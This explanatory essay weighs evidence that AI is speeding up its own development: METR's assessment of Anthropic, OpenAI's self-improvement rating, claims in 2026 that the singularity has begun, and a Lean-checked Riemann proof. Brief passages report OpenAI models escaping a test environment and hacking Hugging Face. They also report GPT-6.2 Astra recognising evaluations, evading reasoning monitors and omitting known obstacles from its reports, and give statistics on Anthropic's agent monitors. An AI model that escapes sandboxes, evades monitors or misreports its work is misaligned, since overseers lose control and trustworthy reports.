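Suppose scores rose by 14 points a year before October 2025. Speeding that up by a factor of 1.9 would give about 27 points a year, with METR's interval running from 21 to 39. After one year at the central estimate, the best model would score nearly 13 points above the earlier trend. METR also describes the speedup by saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, as quoted in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

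The factor depends partly on the scale, because index points have no natural unit. A bend in Anthropic's index is informative mainly because the scores had previously followed a nearly straight line.

### Few models and a choice of dates

Anthropic fitted that straight line to only eight models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The line's slope was about 13.6 points a year. The next Opus model, 4.7, scored about one point above the line, within the margin of error. At that stage, a single exceptional model, Mythos Preview, was the main sign of anything unusual.

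One exceptional model can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose scores keep rising at 14 points a year, but six months after the chosen date a new technique permanently adds six points. If Anthropic finishes a model every two months, and a second line is fitted to the scores from the year after that date, starting where the first line ends, it will be 1.5 times as steep as the first. That equals the lower end of METR's interval, even though the underlying pace never changed. Choosing the date after seeing the data exaggerates the effect, because analysts tend to pick the point where the line bends most.

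Later models can separate the two explanations. After a single jump, the gap between new scores and the old line stays the same, while after a real change of pace it keeps growing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos followed by the old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

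METR calls three recent unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had estimated a factor of 1.7 without METR's newest data. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, so the gap was still growing. This is fairly good evidence against a single jump, but it depends on scores that outsiders cannot reproduce.

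The acceleration factor depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the recent one. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic may have understated its previous progress. If the true earlier rate was 20 per cent higher than measured, a factor of 1.9 falls to 1.6.

Progress on the public index was fast during METR's comparison period. Epoch AI applied a similar method to the best scores from any company and found that growth accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024. Almost all of METR's comparison period comes after that date, so Anthropic's recent pace is about twice a rate that was high for the industry. However, Anthropic itself could have progressed slowly for part of that period while other companies held the lead.

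METR also said the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Real research includes many "messy" tasks, where success is harder to define. The index, like time horizons, may therefore rise faster than general research ability.

### How much of it AI caused

A steeper line does not show why progress sped up, but METR was confident that computing power was not the reason. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but rapid growth in its use had already contributed to the earlier slope. That growth would have had to speed up to make the slope steeper, and METR found that it had not.

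Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered more hiring, new data and a major research breakthrough as explanations for the acceleration. METR thought any of these might have started it, but did not think they could explain why it had lasted. That argument is weaker than the one about computing power. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 also lasted well over a year, and Epoch AI connects it with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. AI systems contributed little to research when that acceleration began. A new training method can therefore raise the rate of progress by a similar amount and for a long time.

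METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration must therefore rest largely on other evidence, most of which Anthropic withheld. If A is the total acceleration factor and s is the share due to AI, then

pace with AI's help alone = 1 + s·(A − 1)

With s at 0.8, a total factor of 2 means that AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. This AI-only factor is 1.24 at the bottom of METR's overall range and 2.6 at the top. The index estimate of 1.9 gives an AI-only factor of 1.7, which the AI Futures Project used to revise its dates.

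Anthropic's records of AI's share of the work provide a rough check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share of measured research work at AL4 or above rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

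If the AL4 work took no human time and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To reach 1.7, people would also have to do the remaining work at least 1.26 times as fast. This is plausible because AI collaborates on most of that work, and it fits with researchers telling METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. But the calculation assumes that human time sets the pace, and researchers may also have to wait for computing power. Business Today notes another weakness of the index, that AI systems help to evaluate AI-generated work.

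### Why METR discounted twelvefold gains

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates than METR. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers, and because a gain for one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

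People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a 2025 METR experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers thought AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it.

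The programmers therefore thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast as normal when their real speed was 0.84 times normal, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce a reported 12-fold gain only to 8-fold. The experiment shows that such reports are unreliable, but it does not show how large the error is with much better models. Anthropic's employees also use AI far more than programmers did in early 2025.

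Part of the difference could come from what employees mean by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The claim passes only if AI is as useful to the company as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. Someone who becomes 12 times as fast at half of a job, and no faster at the rest, finishes the whole job only 1.85 times as fast.

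Even if every researcher really became 12 times as productive, progress would not be 12 times as fast. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as in the earlier calculation, effort is multiplied by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is therefore compatible with very large gains for individuals as well as modest ones, which is why the polls add little to it.

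Code output can be measured without relying on employees' impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), writing for METR but giving his own view, calculated what the figure would mean, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All the standard economic models he used implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. That assumption about the code is doubtful because people tend to write only the code they need, while an agent can produce far more for the same project.

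### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing parts. METR published its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The report includes a table of important evidence that indicates what METR could and could not discuss.

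Outsiders therefore cannot check three of the main steps. They can see little of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate, and Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Scores for released models are easier to test, because other organisations can run the same benchmarks.

McCandlish said that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, since a list of the most useful ways to automate research would help competitors. For the same reason, developers are most likely to withhold the most important evidence from outsiders.

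Full access would not have settled the question for METR, because much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR's own team disagreed on some points. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

There are some reasons to trust that judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not trying to confirm an existing belief. But METR depended on Anthropic for nearly all of the data, and a second team with the same access could have weighed the data differently.

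### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

AI companies use such evidence to decide when they need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Rodriguez describes this as the point where AI speeds up research enough that two years of progress happen in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

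Anthropic had previously argued that its models were well short of this point. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in the company's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

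Anthropic was more cautious in its next risk report, published on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to show whether a model was below the danger level.

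METR reviewed the public August report and a private version with more data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, which still did not establish a doubling.

After METR's November assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. METR's figures are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the threshold corresponds to a factor of 2 and METR's range is 1.3 to 3. METR's best estimate is at the threshold if Anthropic counts all acceleration, but slightly below it, at 1.8, if Anthropic counts only the part due to AI.

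McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report within weeks on how fast Anthropic was progressing and where it stood relative to its policy.

An observed doubling in the pace of progress is a late warning. METR's analysis dates the change in pace to around October 2025, about 13 months before the public learned of it. If the pace really did double then, Anthropic gained roughly an extra year of progress, measured at the old rate, while the evidence accumulated. Measures of how much work AI does can change sooner, as the AL4 share did between February and August, but linking them to the pace of progress requires a separate argument.

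The safeguards also have to keep up. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked each action before the agent could carry it out. In a month, it made more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards, and Anthropic sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. The monitors cover a great deal of activity, but these figures don't measure how much misconduct they miss.

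### OpenAI's "High" rating

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, another post by Mowshowitz on thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra was the first model it had deployed externally at that level. GPT-6.2 Sol, a related model released with Astra, did not reach the "High" level.

OpenAI defined the level in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which has a similar purpose to Anthropic's policy. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

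| Company and level | Condition | Rough acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An able engineering assistant for every researcher | 1.3 |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Two years of progress in one | 2 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time | 5 |

The first factor is only an illustration, because it is the gain calculated earlier for doubling labour alone. It shows that a model can be rated High even if the acceleration is much smaller than METR estimated at Anthropic. The rating describes the model's ability to help, and OpenAI could give it without any change in the measured pace of its research.

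The level is also well below full automation, because an able assistant still needs a researcher to choose the question and judge the answer. A company could remain at High for years if AI became excellent at engineering but not at choosing promising experiments.

OpenAI's tests give another reason for caution about handing research to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in response to such risks. Researchers will lose some of the time the model saves if they have to recheck what it tells them.

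## Claims in 2026 that the singularity has begun

METR estimated how much faster progress had become at one company. During 2026, several technology leaders and commentators made the much larger claim that the singularity had already begun.

### What Musk, Altman and others said

In January, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that people had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer. In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said only that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports his remark and adds that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed such talk as made up.

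Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 25 July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Altman expected the singularity to be hugely positive. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he saw continuing exponential progress rather than a single tipping point. He had already written in a June 2025 blog post that "the takeoff has started". He also predicted there that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026, which this year's mathematics bears out, and that robots doing physical work would be commonplace by 2027.

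The commentator Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, gave more evidence on 28 November. He listed events from a single week:

- An Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.
- Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation, five hours apart.
- A Stanford physicist posted a proposal for quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra.
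- In 22 minutes, a historian and the same model worked out who had probably drawn an unsigned sketchbook from 1808.

Bauschard warned that several of these results had not been independently checked. He said his argument relied on the overall pattern, in which AI produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI.

### The status of the Riemann proof

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The function is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed.

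Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026, after six weeks of work with Claude, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It ran to about 17 million lines. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it after confirming four things:

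1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Two mathematicians ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend on Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproved assumptions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reached the same result on different computers. A team at Anthropic then cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version also passed Rubinstein's checks, and that Alpöge had been joking when he said the written proof was over 250,000 pages long.

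The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, although people do not yet understand it well. Rubinstein's 265-page explanation still leaves thirteen intermediate claims without a written proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

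### Marcus and Quiggin reply

Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objects that, as far as he knows, none of the company leaders has defined the word. He tries several definitions himself and argues that the world meets none of them:

- **Technology beyond human control.** People can still switch AI off. A person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a physical firewall would have prevented it.
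- **People merging with AI.** Brain implants are nowhere near what Kurzweil describes.
- **A future nobody can foresee.** Marcus does not think we have reached that point.
- **Good's ultraintelligent machine.** Marcus lists ten tasks from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, current AI can do at most two.

He also points to companies that are rehiring people after boasting that AI had replaced them. He doubts that people will ever remember a single moment as the singularity, and does not expect such a moment this decade.

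The ten tasks are a good test of whether machines surpass people at everything, but a weaker test of whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because AI could speed up its own development while still failing at many human tasks. Hiring and productivity figures might both be slow to reflect an explosion inside AI laboratories. Marcus weakens his argument about control by admitting that some AI is already poorly controlled, though he is right that this isn't new.

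In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. Most of the essay reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. In that review, he argued that people who work with computers mistake rapid change in their own field for rapid change everywhere. He wrote that he could download shelves of books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time. He added that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that biotechnology had recently produced nothing to match penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

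This is a good objection to von Neumann's singularity, which involves technology as a whole. It also held up for years, and Quiggin saw little need to change the review when he republished it in 2012, in *Singularity review repost*. But he wrote it in 2005, so he could not take account of machines that do research. The objection also has less force against Good's version, in which computing would pull ahead first.

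### Turning the claim into a question

A forecaster can assess a claim only if it could turn out to be wrong, which requires a definition, a date and a test that both sides accept in advance. The table gives three possible versions of the claim that the singularity has begun.

| What "begun" means | Question with a date | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AI research sustains its own acceleration | Will progress at two or more AI companies speed up again in 2027, with no faster growth in staff or chips? | Outside evaluators with access to company data |
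| Machines surpass people at all intellectual work | Will one system do all ten of Marcus's tasks by the end of 2027? | Judges whom Marcus and his opponents both accept |
| Existing models of the world stop working | Will more than 30 per cent of results in 2027 fall outside forecasters' 90 per cent ranges? | A fixed list of questions from many fields |

Each test has weaknesses. Progress could speed up again without sustaining itself, and the third test could fail because the forecasters were overconfident. Still, their results could differ, so someone who says "the singularity has begun" should say which test they would bet on.

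In July, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at 11 per cent, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Singularity*. This question is easy to settle, but the result wouldn't establish whether OpenAI has AGI, because the company could announce it without having it or have it without announcing it.

### A starting probability

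Before looking at the latest evidence, a forecaster needs a starting probability, which usually comes from a reference class of similar cases. One simple class is the years of AI research so far. The field dates from 1956, so it had completed 70 years by the end of 2025. Suppose none of them brought a self-sustaining explosion. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next try as

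(successes + 1) / (tries + 2)

which gives 1/72, or 1.4 per cent, for 2026.

The rule treats every success rate as equally likely at the outset, which is far too generous to a new field. In 1956 it would have given AI an even chance of success in its first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Davidson, who also studied explosive growth, addressed this in 2021 with what he called semi-informative priors. He applied them to AGI, using only general facts such as when the research began, how often comparable projects have succeeded and how fast research effort has grown. If p is the chance of success in the first year, the chance after n years of failure is

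1 / (1/p + n)

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson preferred a value of about 1/300, based on cases such as ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures. After 70 years of failure, that value gives a 1/370 chance, or 0.27 per cent, of success in the next year.

Davidson also counted tries by research effort instead of by year, because a year of AI research now involves far more work than a year in the 1960s. If the total effort ever spent on AI doubles every three years, the next year adds 26 per cent to everything done before. Applying Laplace's rule to many small, equal units of effort then gives a chance of success that year of 0.26/1.26, or about 21 per cent. This version also gives too high a chance for a new field, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class.

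### Updating on evidence

The forecaster then asks how much more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1/72 means odds of 1 to 71. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 10 to 71, which is a probability of 10/81, or about 12 per cent. The table shows how the result depends on the starting probability.

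| Basis | Starting probability | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance of 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Laplace's rule, by year | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 58% |
| Laplace's rule, by research effort | 21% | 44% | 72% | 96% |

Two people can therefore agree on the evidence and still reach probabilities of 3 per cent and 72 per cent. Someone who starts with a higher probability because of METR's report must not count its findings again as new evidence.

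Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Bauschard's examples mostly come from a few closely related models. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that models this good at research exist if an explosion has begun, and a 30 per cent chance if it has not. Each of five impressive results has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if such models exist, and a 5 per cent chance if they do not.

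The first result then has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. The correct combined ratio for all five is only 3.0, which raises Laplace's 1.4 per cent to 4 per cent. Treating them as independent would give a ratio of about 136 and a probability of 66 per cent. After one or two results the forecaster already knows that strong models exist, so more results of the same kind add almost nothing. It would be more informative if AI companies slowed their hiring because machines were doing the research, since strong models alone would not cause that.

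### What the Riemann proof implies

By November there was already good evidence that AI was strong at mathematics. OpenAI had claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and in October it published a better bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices, which independent mathematicians have since written up and extended. The useful question is therefore how probable the Riemann proof was if AI was strong at mathematics but there was no runaway loop.

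It was probably not very unlikely. Models are easier to train for mathematics and programming than for most research. Companies had also begun to compete to solve famous problems. Alpöge chose a promising approach before Claude made advances beyond his command of the subject, so the project did not require a machine that could set its own direction.

Suppose the proof had a 15 per cent chance of appearing in 2026 without a loop and a 30 per cent chance with one. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the probability of a loop from 1.4 per cent to 2.7 per cent. Even if a loop had made the proof certain, the ratio would be 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and the probability would reach only about 9 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but the ratio is limited in the same way for any result that ordinary progress could plausibly have produced.

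There are reasons to give the proof more weight. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that in August Anthropic did not expect its methods at the time to lead to a proof. Bauschard considers the three months between Claude's partial result and the full proof the most important fact. He also cites Yudkowsky's observation that people had for decades named this problem as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A sign named in advance is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. But the people who chose this sign may have assumed that a machine able to prove the hypothesis would be good at everything else too.

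That assumption is the main point of disagreement. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels, because progress in both comes from great persistence in collecting many easy gains. If so, sudden success in mathematics makes sudden success in AI research more likely. However, a proof is easy to check, while testing a new training method may take a long and expensive experiment. The proof supports the first half of Bauschard's pattern, that AI produces new knowledge, but provides little evidence about whether that knowledge leads to better AI. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is more relevant to this second half.

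The matrix result seems more relevant to AI development, since models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. But it is a bound for extremely large matrices, and the methods behind earlier records were too cumbersome for practical use.

### Incentives and earlier announcements

Musk and Altman run companies that benefit if investors believe AI is about to transform the world. This makes their claims less informative, though it does not make them false. If Altman had an 80 per cent chance of announcing a singularity when one had begun and a 40 per cent chance when it had not, his statement would have a likelihood ratio of 2. His announcement of a takeoff in 2025 suggests that the second figure may be higher, which would lower the ratio. Marcus notes that Musk has talked about the singularity since at least 2017, and that his promise of AGI by 2025 failed. Marcus also has incentives,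 because he is a well-known sceptic and judges his own list of tasks.

The timing of the Riemann proof also attracted attention, because Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time that week. ETV Bharat reports that Alpöge told Anthropic's chief executive about the solution on Sunday and suggested that he had waited until after Thursday's share launch to publish it. Publishing earlier would have done more to raise the launch price. His motives do not affect the results of the computer checks.

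People have announced imminent change since AI research began. Hot Air's *When is the Singularity?* (2016) cites a 1958 newspaper report that the US Navy planned to build a "thinking machine" based on an early neural network. A few years later John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told his Pentagon funders that building a machine with human-level intelligence would take just a decade. Fair Observer mentions a New York Times report from June 2023 about the idea that the singularity had already arrived in Silicon Valley. This record is a reason to give little weight to an announcement alone, but it doesn't prove that every later announcement will be wrong.

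### When a low base rate misleads

A forecaster who always starts from a low probability might dismiss a real transition. Someone who starts from Laplace's 1.4 per cent needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 71 to reach even odds. The early stages of an intelligence explosion might not produce evidence that strong, because fast ordinary progress would look much the same.

Experts accepted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days, even though such claims are rarely correct, because the Lean checks it passed would almost certainly have exposed a mistake. Nobody has an equally decisive test for the singularity. Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the site's earlier headlines on the hypothesis, including one from 2008 about a claimed proof and another about the mathematicians who rejected it. If only one announced proof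 in 1,000 were correct, and a false one would pass all the Lean checks once in a million times, a proof that passed would still have odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky suggests looking for causes that build up before their effects are visible. Water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit shows no bubbles, but someone who knows that it boils at 212 can predict that it will boil if it keeps warming. In January 2020 there were few COVID-19 cases and no sense of a global emergency, yet case numbers were growing fast enough for some people to predict closed schools and full hospitals.

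Karnofsky thinks the impressiveness of AI systems is a poor measure of progress. AI doesn't advance steadily from passing a fourth-grade science exam to doing Nobel Prize work; computers beat the best human chess players long before they could reliably tell cats from dogs. AI might also match the abilities of insects, then mice, then monkeys, and show little sign of doing science until near the end. Researchers he knows disagree about whether the same new result is huge or minor. He therefore prefers to track measurable inputs that change regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models.

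In 2021 he gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2060. He defined it as AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future, and focused on systems that could automate nearly all the human work behind scientific progress. He also mentioned that AI might master tasks that take a person one second, then ten seconds and so on, but thought forecasting from this would be confusing. METR later based its time horizons on nearly the same idea.

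The comparison with water is imperfect because physicists know water's boiling point from experiment, while Cunningham and colleagues could only estimate roughly how much each gain in AI capability must increase research effort before the loop sustains itself. A forecaster can therefore see AI getting closer to that threshold without knowing how far away it is.

Some decisions do not depend on knowing whether a singularity has begun. The newsletter Telling the Future takes no position on whether one is approaching, and gives more weight to the harm that large numbers of AI agents could do to banks or the internet in the next few years. Even someone who puts the chance that an intelligence explosion has begun at 4 per cent should pay for a precaution if, in that case, it would prevent damage worth more than 25 times its cost.
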